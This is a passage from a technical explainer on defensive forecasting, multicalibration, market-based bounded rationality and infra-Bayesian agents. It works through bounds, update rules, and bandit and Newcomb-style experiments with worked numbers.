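| 0.74 | +0.19 | +0.33 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| 0.75 | +0.18 | +0.32 | −0.54 | −0.04 |
| 1 | +0.02 | +0.08 | −1.00 | −0.90 |

The search begins at 0.5, where S is positive, so it keeps the upper half of the range. At 0.75 S is negative, so it keeps the part below. Ten halvings narrow the range to a thousandth, and the forecast is about 0.74. At that price, the evidence that middling forecasts were too low exactly balances the evidence that the confident one was too high. (The three earlier forecasts are arbitrary. A forecaster following the rule from the start would have said 1 in the second round, because the only error so far was positive.)

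### The error bound and the running cost

This method guarantees that after any number of rounds T, and for every probability q, the errors weighted by closeness to q add up to at most √T in either direction. To prove this, let eₜ be the error yₜ − pₜ, and let Q be the sum of K(pᵢ, pⱼ) × eᵢ × eⱼ over all pairs of rounds so far. Each new round adds 2eₜS(pₜ) + K(pₜ, pₜ)eₜ² to Q. The first term is twice the sceptic's gain, which the rule keeps at zero or below, and the second is at most 1 with this kernel. Q is therefore at most T after T rounds, and the guarantee follows by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

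For example, suppose a forecaster uses a narrow kernel for 10,000 rounds, and 5,000 of its forecasts are very close to 70% while the rest are far from it. The errors in those 5,000 forecasts total at most about 100, so the answer was yes in between about 68% and 72% of them. If only 200 forecasts were close to 70%, the same bound would allow an error of 50 percentage points and be useless.

Perdomo and Recht state the general version. For any test function h that the kernel can represent, a sceptic who bought h(p) shares every round would have gained at most ‖h‖√T after T rounds, where ‖h‖ is the function's norm, a measure of size that is large for functions with sharp jumps. With a test of norm 1, a sceptic could profit from a flaw worth 50 cents a round for at most four rounds, and from a flaw worth one cent for at most 10,000. For a 50-cent flaw, the corresponding limit for a logical inductor's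 20th trader was over 12 million days. The four-round bound is short enough to be useful in practice, though the comparison favours defensive forecasting, because the logical inductor's market has to deal with every efficient trader and the kernel covers only smooth functions.

The method also takes little computation to run. To make the 10,001st forecast with ten halvings, a program evaluates the kernel about 100,000 times. All 10,000 earlier forecasts together take about 500 million evaluations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes. The computation per forecast grows in proportion to the number of past rounds. Perdomo and Recht show that when the test functions are combinations of d fixed features, a program can avoid this growth by keeping a running total, so each forecast takes time roughly proportional to d.

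The experiments in the original paper are small and use artificial data. Vovk and colleagues ran the method on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, with a kernel much narrower than the one above. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, a standard estimate based on the running frequency. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change and climbed after the second, but lingered around one half on the way up. The defensive forecaster uses no hypotheses about the coin, unlike the Bayesian with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin.

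### What the small family of tests gives up

Perdomo and Recht point out that good calibration doesn't make a forecast informative. Suppose an engineer wants a quantile forecast, an upper limit that the outcome stays below 90% of the time. The defensive rule for that goal outputs the largest possible value on some rounds and the smallest possible on others, in a proportion that gives 90% coverage, without using any outcomes. Logical induction rules out such tricks in the long run because some efficient trader would exploit them. With a small family of tests, the engineer has to anticipate the trick and add a test that catches it.

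Adding tests is easy. The kernel can compare the circumstances of each round, such as today's air pressure, as well as the forecasts. Adding kernels for separate goals can produce one forecaster that is calibrated and has a squared error nearly as low as that of the best linear predictor in hindsight. In another variant, the forecaster competes with N experts, and its total log loss exceeds the best expert's by at most log N, the same bound as for a Bayesian who gives N hypotheses equal prior weight. None of these guarantees helps if the linear predictors or the experts are all poor.

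Defensive forecasting retains a weakened form of self-reference. The statistician Philip Dawid described an adversary who makes the answer yes whenever the forecast is below one half and no otherwise. No forecaster who announces a definite number can be calibrated against him in the strict sense. The defensive forecaster's probabilities approach one half, where continuous tests give nearly the same result for forecasts on either side. A logical inductor handles sentences about its own prices in the same way. The forecaster can also achieve ordinary calibration by randomly rounding each probability to a neighbouring point on a grid, so that 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. The adversary has to choose his answer before seeing the rounded forecast.

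However, a defensive forecaster doesn't account for the logical relations between claims. Given mathematical questions and suitable features, it might well learn that late digits of pi are 7 about a tenth of the time. But it forecasts each question separately, and nothing makes its probabilities for a claim and the claim's negation add up to one. It also needs the answers promptly, whereas a logical inductor can wait indefinitely for a proof. In principle the method extends to joint forecasts. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Takemura with a 2004 proof that the forecaster can still defeat the sceptic when the outcome is a point in any compact space, which covers the joint truth values of 20 sentences. The proof shows only that a good forecast exists. A forecast over 20 sentences is a list of about a million probabilities, and halving an interval no longer finds it.

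### Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Machine learning researchers use a similar exchange between forecasts and tests to repair trained predictors. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% chance of an illness, and 300 of them get it, so the model is calibrated. But if 200 of the 500 patients over 60 fall ill, compared with 100 of the other 500, the forecast is ten percentage points too low for the older patients and ten too high for the rest. A multicalibrated predictor is approximately calibrated on every group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap.

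*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) sets out the definition and a correction procedure, a version of which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used in 2018. The procedure divides the range of forecasts into bins. The error for a group d and a bin is the gap between forecast and true probability, averaged over the whole population, with anyone outside the group or the bin counted as zero. The procedure searches for a group and bin where the measured error is at least 3ε/5, for a chosen tolerance ε. If it finds one, it moves those forecasts by ε/5 in the right direction and searches again.

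With ε = 0.05, the error for the older patients above is 0.05, because the ten-point gap applies to half the population. With wide bins and no sampling noise, the procedure raises their forecast one point at a time and stops at about 35%, although the true rate is 40%. The tolerance is even looser for small groups, and forecasts for a group that made up one patient in twenty could be 60 points off without triggering a correction. Accurate forecasts for small groups therefore require a much smaller ε and much more data.

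The procedure always finishes. If the sample is large enough for each measured error to be within ε/5 of the true error, every correction lowers the average squared distance between forecasts and true probabilities by at least 3ε²/25. That distance starts at 1 or less, so the procedure makes at most 25/(3ε²) corrections, or about 830 when ε is 0.1.

Finding a group on which the forecasts fail takes the most computation. A short list of groups is easy to check, but the collection may be enormous, such as every group that a small decision tree could pick out. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) uses a weak learner for this search, an ordinary training routine that only has to find some group with a detectable error when one exists. The number of examples needed for each search grows with the complexity of the collection and with 1/ε². This is quite practical, because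 engineers already have good routines for training small classifiers, and the procedure needs only the original model's forecasts and some labelled examples, not its weights.

Outcome indistinguishability restates the goal as a guessing game. A program called a distinguisher receives a person, the forecast for that person, and an outcome, which is either real or simulated by a random draw with the forecast as its probability. The distinguisher's advantage is the difference between its chances of outputting "real" in the two cases. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), by Dwork and colleagues, relates that advantage to multicalibration errors on the groups that the distinguisher picks out. The distinguisher therefore has only a small advantage against a predictor that is multicalibrated on those groups. Perdomo and Recht prove the counterpart for defensive forecasting. On every test that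 the method covers, the outcomes look as though they were drawn from the forecasts, even if an adversary chose them.

This is directly useful for making decisions. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, treat calibration measures as measures of how easily someone could tell the predicted world from the real one, and ask what each measure means for people who act on the predictions. Perdomo and Recht answer this for the case where someone takes whichever action would be best if the forecasts were true probabilities, and the forecaster includes tests suited to that person's losses. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the tests are continuous, the total regret over T decisions, compared with the best single action in hindsight, is at most 2√(2T). For 10,000 decisions, that is less than 0.03 per decision.

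Multicalibration gives up more than defensive forecasting does. The usual version assumes that future cases come from the same population as the data, and it produces a fixed predictor that doesn't adjust to the effects of its own forecasts. It doesn't assign probabilities to logical sentences and has no universality guarantee. But the user can choose exactly which failures to rule out and calculate how much data that will take.

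### Markets that choose actions

The methods so far protect a forecaster from losing money to bettors. A market can also learn as money moves between the bettors. Suppose two bettors start with $1 each, and one believes that a coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Each bets to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. The opening price of heads is 50 cents, and after one head the bettors have $1.60 and 40 cents. Bayes' rule gives the same four-to-one odds, and the next price, 68 cents, equals the Bayesian's next forecast. This market is equivalent to a Bayesian learner, so it makes the same mistake on a fair coin. To do better, it needs bettors that respond to the price and to the market's past errors.

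Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use a market to choose actions. On each round the agent faces a finite set of options. It estimates the reward it will get, then picks an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given. Each hypothesis likewise outputs a recommended option and a promised reward.

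Their criterion has two conditions. First, the agent must not overestimate, meaning that in the long run its average estimate is no higher than its average reward. Second, to justify ignoring a hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations on infinitely many rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of reward minus promise over those tests, must fall without limit across the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

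Suppose the options on round t are a guaranteed payment of xₜ and a bet that pays the 2ᵗth binary digit of pi. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises xₜ. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can't keep estimating less than xₜ. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent's tests are unrelated to the digits, this hypothesis gains about 0.01 per test, so the agent can't keep estimating less than 0.49 either. The same holds for promises closer to one half. Because the agent must also earn what it estimates, it has to learn to take the payment when xₜ is above one half and the bet when xₜ is below, unless it can predict the digits.

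An auction achieves this. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so none is shut out forever.

Suppose one hypothesis promises 0.6 and reliably earns it, while another promises 0.9 but always earns nothing. The second wins an early auction, loses its stake and has to wait for its allowance to build up again. The paper's example allowance is 1/(n × i²) for the ith hypothesis on round n. If the bad hypothesis is first on the list, the total number of rounds must grow by about 82% before each new test, so it is tested roughly two dozen times in the first million rounds.

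That allowance would be a poor choice in practice. The tenth hypothesis on the list would need about 10²⁷ rounds to save up 0.6 and win its first auction against the reliable one. Replacing n by √n still satisfies the paper's requirements and cuts the wait to about 1,100 rounds, but it allows more overestimation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's total overestimation never exceeds the total allowance handed out, which over a million rounds is about 24 with the first schedule and about 3,300 with the second. Even 3,300 is only about 0.003 per round, so an engineer would probably accept that.

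The auction takes little computation because the agent only has to find the highest bid. It doesn't search for a price that balances everyone's trades, and since it sees each reward at once, it has no plausible worlds to keep track of. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t), the agent runs in time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q can grow as slowly as the programmer likes, though a slower q means adding hypotheses more slowly. Some overhead is unavoidable, for much the same reason that a logical inductor can't be as fast as its traders. Without it, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. The theory allows any list of hypotheses, and the paper mentions three-layer neural networks as one possibility.

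Unlike the forecasting methods, this one deals with self-reference directly. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that takes the second option always gets nothing, so the agent learns to take the first. Measured by regret it does badly, because the option it rejected would have paid 1. An agent that can randomise in a way its environment can't predict can drive its average regret towards zero even here, using existing algorithms for adversarial bandit problems. The paper acknowledges that artificial agents can nearly always randomise like this. The existing algorithms, which are two decades old, are therefore probably the better choice for most engineers.

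They reply that low regret can be the wrong goal. In one of their examples, p is the probability that the agent takes option A. Option A gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and option B gives p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes B gets only 0.25 but has zero regret. The objection is fair, but it applies only where rewards depend on someone's prediction of the agent's behaviour.

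The theory also has serious gaps. It covers only the reward on the current round, not giving up reward now to gain more later, which is what most reinforcement learning is about. The guarantee that the agent does at least as well as a reliable hypothesis holds only in the limit. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to logical sentences, and the paper leaves open whether a stronger criterion could restore the coherence that logical inductors have.

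### Who influenced whom

Defensive forecasting is older than logical induction. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Leonid Levin with essentially introducing the version that uses continuous bets, and says that Kakade and Foster, and Takemura and his co-authors, later rediscovered it. It traces the randomised version to Foster and Vohra's 1998 work on calibration. At least one commenter in the online discussion of logical induction has called defensive forecasting its historical precursor.

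That is right about the dates and the mathematics, but it is harder to say whether one line of work influenced the other. In their introduction, Garrabrant and colleagues compare their share prices to 2012 work on prediction markets by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, and present their criterion as a weaker form of the betting arguments that Ramsey and de Finetti made for probability theory in the 1920s and 1930s. Both lines of work could have started from those earlier arguments.

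Multicalibration was introduced two years after logical induction but seems to have arisen independently, from concerns about fairness between groups and from the study of pseudorandomness in theoretical computer science. Its usefulness is good evidence that designing forecasts to pass a limited set of tests works in practice, but not that logical induction led anyone to this approach.

Oesterheld and his co-authors say that logical induction partly inspired their theory of bounded inductive rationality, and one of them, Demski, worked at the institute that produced logical induction. They conjecture that one could build their kind of agent from a logical inductor with some added randomness. They instead built an auction that needs no logical inductor, and they list as an open question whether the theory can help anyone make better real-world systems.

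## Running an infra-Bayesian agent on small problems

Infra-Bayesian agents also choose actions, but they follow the maximin rule instead of holding an auction to find out which hypothesis is reliable. To run such an agent, a programmer needs a way to store its beliefs, a rule for revising them when observations arrive, and a way to find the maximin policy. A reader can check all three by hand on small problems. In May 2026, a group of researchers described a program that implements them.

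### A-measures and infradistributions

Take a bet f whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A probability distribution μ gives it an expected value, written E_μ[f]. An a-measure adds two numbers to the distribution, a scale λ and an offset b, neither of which can be negative. It values the bet at

λ × E_μ[f] + b

An ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. With λ = 0.3 and b = 0.35, a bet with an expected payoff of 0.2 has a value of 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.41. In simple cases, you can read λ as the probability that the bet matters, and b as what the agent expects to earn from the cases where it doesn't.

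An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that serves as the agent's beliefs. A bet's lower expectation is the lowest value that any a-measure in the set gives it. The set has to meet several conditions:

- It has at least one member, and it includes its own boundary and every weighted average of its members.
- A bet that always pays 0 has a lower expectation of 0, and a bet that always pays 1 has a lower expectation of 1.
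- A small change in a bet's payoffs makes only a small change in its lower expectation.
- The set already contains everything that one could add without changing any lower expectation.

Because of the last condition, any two different infradistributions assign different values to at least one bet. (The full definition also allows members with some negative probabilities if the offset is large enough to cover them, but these members never determine a lower expectation.) A program needs to store only the a-measures that can be the worst case for some bet, and small problems may have just two or three of these.

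A credal set is the special case of an infradistribution where every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in the mathematics wiki nLab, says that infradistributions generalise credal sets, which generalise probability distributions. For the urn with between 30 and 70 red balls out of 100, a program would store two distributions, one with a 0.3 chance of red and one with a 0.7 chance.

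The theory has two ways of combining hypotheses. Suppose a second urn has between 50 and 90 red balls. If a fair coin decides which urn is used, the agent uses a classical mixture, which averages the two lower expectations. A ticket that pays $1 for red is then worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 40 cents. If the agent has no idea how the urn will be chosen, it uses a Knightian mixture, which takes the worst case over both sets. The ticket is then worth 30 cents. A programmer can nest the two, for instance by using Knightian uncertainty about which kind of world the agent is in and ordinary probabilities within each kind.

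### Updating without abandoning the plan

Credal sets are much older than infra-Bayesianism, and updating them sensibly is harder than it looks. Suppose an agent has Knightian uncertainty between two models of a coin. The first gives heads a probability of 0.8, and the second 0.3. If the coin lands tails, the agent receives a reward of 0.5. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between two actions. Action A yields an expected reward of 0.9 if the first model is right and 0.2 if the second is. Action B yields 0.35 either way.

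Before the toss, the agent can work out what each plan would earn. The plan to take A earns 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 under the first model and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41 under the second. The same calculation for B gives 0.38 and 0.455. The worst cases are 0.41 for A and 0.38 for B, so the agent plans to take A.

Now the coin lands heads, and the agent updates in the obvious way, by conditioning each model on heads separately. A's worst case is now 0.2 and B's is 0.35, so the agent switches to B. It has abandoned its plan, even though the plan was always about what to do after heads.

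The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping a record of what the other branch was worth:

1. For each model, remove the probability of tails. The scales become 0.8 and 0.3.
2. Add what the agent would have earned from tails to the offset. This is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the first model and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the second.
3. Subtract the smaller offset, 0.10, from both. The offsets become 0 and 0.25.
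4. Divide everything by the number that makes a guaranteed payoff of 1 worth exactly 1. Such a payoff is currently worth 0.8 under the first model and 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 under the second, so that number is 0.55.

The first model ends up with a scale of about 1.45 and no offset, and the second with a scale of about 0.55 and an offset of about 0.45.

| Method | Action | First model | Second model | Worst case |
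|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning before the toss | A | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| | B | 0.38 | 0.455 | 0.38 |
| Conditioning each model on heads | A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Infra-Bayesian update on heads | A | 1.31 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| | B | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The agent sticks with plan A because steps 3 and 4 can't change the plans' ranking. They subtract the same amount from every plan's value and divide by the same positive number. A's new value, for example, is (0.41 − 0.10) ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.56.

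Separate conditioning fails because it lets Murphy, the imaginary adversary who picks the worst case, choose again after the toss. Before the toss, Murphy's best reply to A is the second model, but that model also makes tails likely, and tails gives a fairly high reward. Conditioning on heads removes this drawback for Murphy. The infra-Bayesian update allows Murphy only one choice for both heads and tails.

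Once the agent has seen heads, B guarantees it 35 cents and A only 20, so it may seem odd to let the payoff from tails influence the decision. There is good reason to do so if the agent faces the same problem many times and one of the two models is right throughout, because always taking A earns at least 41 cents a round on average, while always taking B could earn as little as 38. For a single toss that is never repeated, the argument is weaker and depends on whether an agent ought to stick to its plans.

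The update also requires the agent to know what it would have done in the branch that didn't happen. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, a fair coin lands and the agent then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Conditioning on heads leaves the agent indifferent, because each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other.

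The offsets break the tie. If the agent would have said "tails" on tails, it carries an offset of 0.5 from COPY and 0.25 from REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" now has a worst case of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for "heads". But if the agent would have said "heads" on tails, the offset from COPY is 0, and "heads" is the better answer, with a worst case of 0.25 instead of 0. A program therefore has to store or recalculate the agent's plans for situations the agent will never be in.

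For classical mixtures, the update works much like Bayes' rule. The agent multiplies each component's weight by a factor, which for an ordinary distribution is the probability of what the agent observed. For the pair of coin models above, the factor would be the 0.55 from step 4, which measures how much the agent's worst case can still change after heads. If, under some component, nothing the agent does can now affect its worst case, the factor is zero and the component drops out.

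The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993. What infra-Bayesianism adds is mainly the connection to reinforcement learning.

### How the unseen branch affects learning

In the coin example, the agent's choice after heads depends on how much tails would have paid. The agent takes A if that amount is more than 44 cents and B if it is less.

The effect is stronger when the evidence is stronger. Suppose the first model gives heads a 99% chance and the second gives it 1%, with the same payoffs for A and B. The coin lands heads, which is 99 times as likely under the first model. If tails would have paid nothing, A's worst case as a plan is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 and B's is 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035. Murphy picks the second model because it makes heads rare, so the agent takes B, acting on the model that the evidence counts heavily against. If tails would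 have paid 1, the worst cases are about 0.90 for A and 0.36 for B, and the agent takes A, acting on the model that the evidence supports.

*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, a blog post with a small simulation of the update rule, also varies the value of the unseen branch. Someone searching for a phone in a dark room has two rival priors about which end it's at, then sees a blinking red light. When the unseen branch has a value of 0, each prior shifts towards the light much as it would under Bayes' rule. When the value is 1, a large extra term appears for the prior that explained the light badly. The post concludes that the agent never really discards the alternative and that its updates become extremely sensitive to outliers.

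The post is right that the unseen branch can matter a great deal, but it seems to get the direction of the effect wrong. It treats the offset as added belief in the neglected hypothesis. The offset is added payoff, which makes Murphy less likely to choose that hypothesis. In the 99% example, the agent followed the evidence because the unseen branch was valued at 1. An engineer building an infra-Bayesian agent has more reason to worry about unseen branches with low values, because they keep poorly supported hypotheses affecting the agent's choices.

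### How the 2026 program works

The May 2026 workshop paper calls its program the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. The phone simulation applied the update rule earlier but didn't choose actions, so the claim seems reasonable if it refers to a complete agent.

The program handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over from one decision to the next. Most of the experiments use bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and may receive a reward. For each arm, the program stores how many times the agent has pulled it and how many of those pulls produced a reward. These two counts are enough because the order of results doesn't matter in these problems.

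A hypothesis about an arm is a list of possible reward probabilities, each with a weight that the program updates by Bayes' rule. If the list starts with 0.3 and 0.7 at equal weight, and the arm pays off on two of three pulls, the weights become 0.3 and 0.7 and the chance of a reward on the next pull is 0.58. The infra-Bayesian part is a list of a-measures that each contain such a hypothesis.

On each round, the program uses the maximin rule to pick a policy from a fixed list of candidates, which may randomise between arms. It then draws an action from that policy, observes the result and updates the a-measures. The update never increases the number of a-measures the program has to store.

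The number of policies is a bigger problem. If probabilities varied in steps of one percentage point, there would be 101 policies for two arms, 5,151 for three, and about four trillion for ten. A more efficient search could avoid checking them all, but the published program relies on its problems being small.

In the first experiment, the researchers checked the code by giving the infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses as a standard Bayesian agent, then running both on four two-armed bandits. With only one a-measure there is no worst case to choose, so the two agents should behave identically. With matched random seeds, their results were identical. This is good evidence that the program performs Bayesian updates correctly, but the experiment doesn't test anything specific to infra-Bayesianism.

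### A bandit that gives only ranges

In the second experiment, the agent knows only that the first arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's is between 0.4 and 0.8. Both chances can change within these ranges on every pull, and an adversary may choose them. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls the second arm. Its average reward is at least 0.4 however the chances change.

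A Bayesian agent needs a prior because it can't act on ranges alone. The researchers compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain that the chances lay at one corner of the allowed region. For example, an agent certain that the chances are 0.7 and 0.4 always pulls the first arm. If the chances are really 0.3 and 0.8, it averages 0.5 less per pull than the better arm would give. The infra-Bayesian agent's shortfall is at most 0.3 per pull, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4.

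A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed region expects 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, so it pulls the second arm every time, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that the Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the ranges don't supply. That is true, though the most obvious prior gives the same behaviour.

The maximin rule is not designed to keep regret low either. An agent minimising its worst-case regret would randomise, pulling the second arm five times in eight. It would lose at most 3/8 × 0.5 when the second arm is better and 5/8 × 0.3 when the first is, which is about 0.19 a pull in both cases. The maximin agent's worst-case regret is more than 50% higher because it chooses only by the lowest reward.

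The agent doesn't learn anything in this experiment, and its designers regard that as correct. Even if the first arm gives high rewards for a long time, an adversary might be making it look attractive in order to cut its rewards once the agent switches. But standard algorithms for adversarial bandits do learn here, as long as the adversary can't foresee their random choices. Since the second arm averages at least 0.4, they would eventually come close to the infra-Bayesian agent's guarantee, and they would do much better than that agent if the first arm was the good one. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that its guarantee holds from the first pull.

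### Newcomb's problem

Most reinforcement learning assumes that the environment responds to what the agent does, not to what it would do. This assumption fails when people or other programs can predict the agent. Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a policy-dependent environment. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

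Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, because the agent can't change what is already in the boxes, and taking both always adds a dollar. Against a perfect predictor, agents that two-box get $1 and agents that one-box get $10.

In the third experiment, the predictor has an accuracy α, between 0.5 (pure guessing) and 1. An agent that always one-boxes earns 10α dollars on average, and one that always two-boxes earns 10(1 − α) + 1 dollars. Both earn $5.50 at α = 0.55. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing earns $9 and two-boxing earns $2. The researchers ran the program at a range of accuracies, averaging over 1,000 episodes. It one-boxed above 0.55 and two-boxed below, which is the choice that earns more in each case.

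This is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers gave the agent the complete table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The agent therefore had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty. With one a-measure for each policy, the lower expectation equals the expected reward, so any program that maximised expected reward over policies would have made the same choices. Evidential decision theory, which treats one's own action as evidence about the prediction, also recommends one-boxing here, but the researchers argue that it does so for the wrong reason and can give the wrong answer in similar problems. They also report that the agent behaved optimally in variants of two other decision problems, some of which require it to randomise.

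Learning to one-box without being told the structure would be much harder. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) treats Newcomb-like choices as a kind of two-armed bandit in which the players don't know how the problem works. A simple learner that tracks the average reward of each action would do badly against the predictor in the 2026 experiment. That predictor responds to the agent's policy, so for any fixed policy two-boxing earns a dollar more, and the learner would drift towards it. The learner would have to compare whole policies to discover the advantage of one-boxing, for example by one-boxing for 100 rounds and then two-boxing for 100.

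The 2026 program handles the predictor by letting the set of a-measures depend directly on the policy. Diffractor and Kosoy originally proposed another method, the "Nirvana trick", which uses ordinary environments that don't depend on the policy. Each environment has a built-in prediction, and if the agent ever acts against it, the agent goes to "Nirvana" and receives an enormous reward. Murphy avoids giving the agent that reward by always picking an environment whose prediction is correct.

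In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, there are two such environments, and the opaque box is full in one and empty in the other. Without the trick, Murphy would always choose the empty box. One-boxing would have a worst case of 0 and two-boxing a worst case of 1, so the agent would two-box. With the trick, Murphy can't give a one-boxer the empty box without sending the agent to Nirvana, so one-boxing guarantees 10 and two-boxing guarantees 1.

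The trick is less reliable if a wrongly predicted agent has little chance to prove the prediction wrong. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller stranded in a desert and offers a lift only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him afterwards. Suppose he is right 99% of the time, and the traveller values being rescued and paying at 0.4, being rescued without paying at 0.5, and dying at 0. In the environment built for a non-payer, the traveller has only a 1% chance of reaching the city, where paying would lead to Nirvana. If Nirvana is worth 100, the worst case is 0.396 for paying and 0.005 for refusing. If Nirvana is worth 1, the worst case for paying falls to 0.01. The agent still makes the right choice, but the margin is so small that a slightly different problem could reverse it.

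Making Nirvana infinitely good solves this difficulty but creates others, including that it doesn't work for policies that randomise. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a more recent introduction that Diffractor and Kosoy now recommend over their own, works through several more problems of this kind with an agent that meets each one repeatedly. In some of them, evidential and causal decision theory both fail. It also states a theorem relating good performance in the translated problem to good performance in the original, under a condition called pseudocausality.

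### The trap bandit and the price of caution

The fourth experiment is the most informative, because the agent learns and its caution measurably lowers its reward. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also occasionally gives a reward of −1,000.

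The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both. The researchers varied how often worlds were risky and the prior probability the Bayesian agents assigned to a risky world. They measured regret against the best policy for an agent that knew the true world. The agents in this table are all "greedy", meaning they always choose the action that currently looks best.

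| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The researchers also tried Bayesian agents that explore by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. This barely helped when the prior was badly wrong, as the median regret was still 595.2.

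These numbers fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap. The trap arm then has an average reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, against 0.3 for the other arm, so each pull of the trap adds an average of 9.6 to regret. In a typical risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent seems to have pulled the trap about once, worked out that it was probably the arm with the higher reward barring catastrophe, and avoided it from then on. The Bayesian with the wrong prior seems to have pulled it about 63 times, probably continuing until its first catastrophe proved that the world was risky. An agent that did this would suffer a catastrophe in about 63% of runs, close to the 65% in the table.

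In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent chose that arm 99 times out of 100. It earned about 30 instead of the roughly 70 it could have earned. It also never learned that the world was safe, because it avoided the only arm that could have provided evidence of this. Exploring wouldn't have helped much, since even 100 pulls of that arm without a catastrophe would only reduce the odds of a risky world to about 37% of their initial value.

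Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how likely the dangerous case is. Suppose there is a chance w that the agent faces the mostly risky setting, and otherwise it faces the mostly safe one. Compared with the Bayesian whose prior is 1%, the infra-Bayesian agent saves 609.6 − 9.6 = 600 in the first case and loses 39.6 − 0.4 = 39.2 in the second. The two agents break even when

600 × w = 39.2 × (1 − w)

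which gives w = 39.2 ÷ 639.2, or about 6%. This is only a rough figure, because it uses medians, and an exact comparison would need average regret. The averages could differ noticeably from the medians, given that the infra-Bayesian agent's regret in risky settings is 9.6 in a typical run but 144 at the 95th percentile.

An engineer who can say whether the chance of a risky world is above or below 6% already has most of what a Bayesian agent needs. Once the agent has worked out which arm gives more reward, pulling that arm gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so the agent avoids it if it thinks the chance of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian agent told that the chance was 6% would therefore avoid the arm. So would one that had no information and started at 50%, and its results would probably have been very close to those of the infra-Bayesian agent, including the losses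 in safe worlds.

The large difference in the table therefore arises because the Bayesian agent was 99% sure of something that was false in 99% of cases. Real systems can be that wrong, especially if their designers never thought of the danger. But the infra-Bayesian agent did well because its designers had thought of the danger and put the risky worlds in its set. Without those worlds, it would have had no reason to avoid the trap. The experiment is a reasonable argument for using infra-Bayesian methods where designers can name a catastrophe but have no idea how likely it is, and where playing safe means giving up little.

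### From single decisions to longer problems

The researchers acknowledge three limits of the program. It has no states that change as the agent acts, so it can't represent a robot moving through a building or a conversation in which early replies affect later ones. It lists its hypotheses explicitly instead of using function approximation, which neural networks use to handle situations too numerous to list. Its regret can also grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average regret per round may not shrink with experience.

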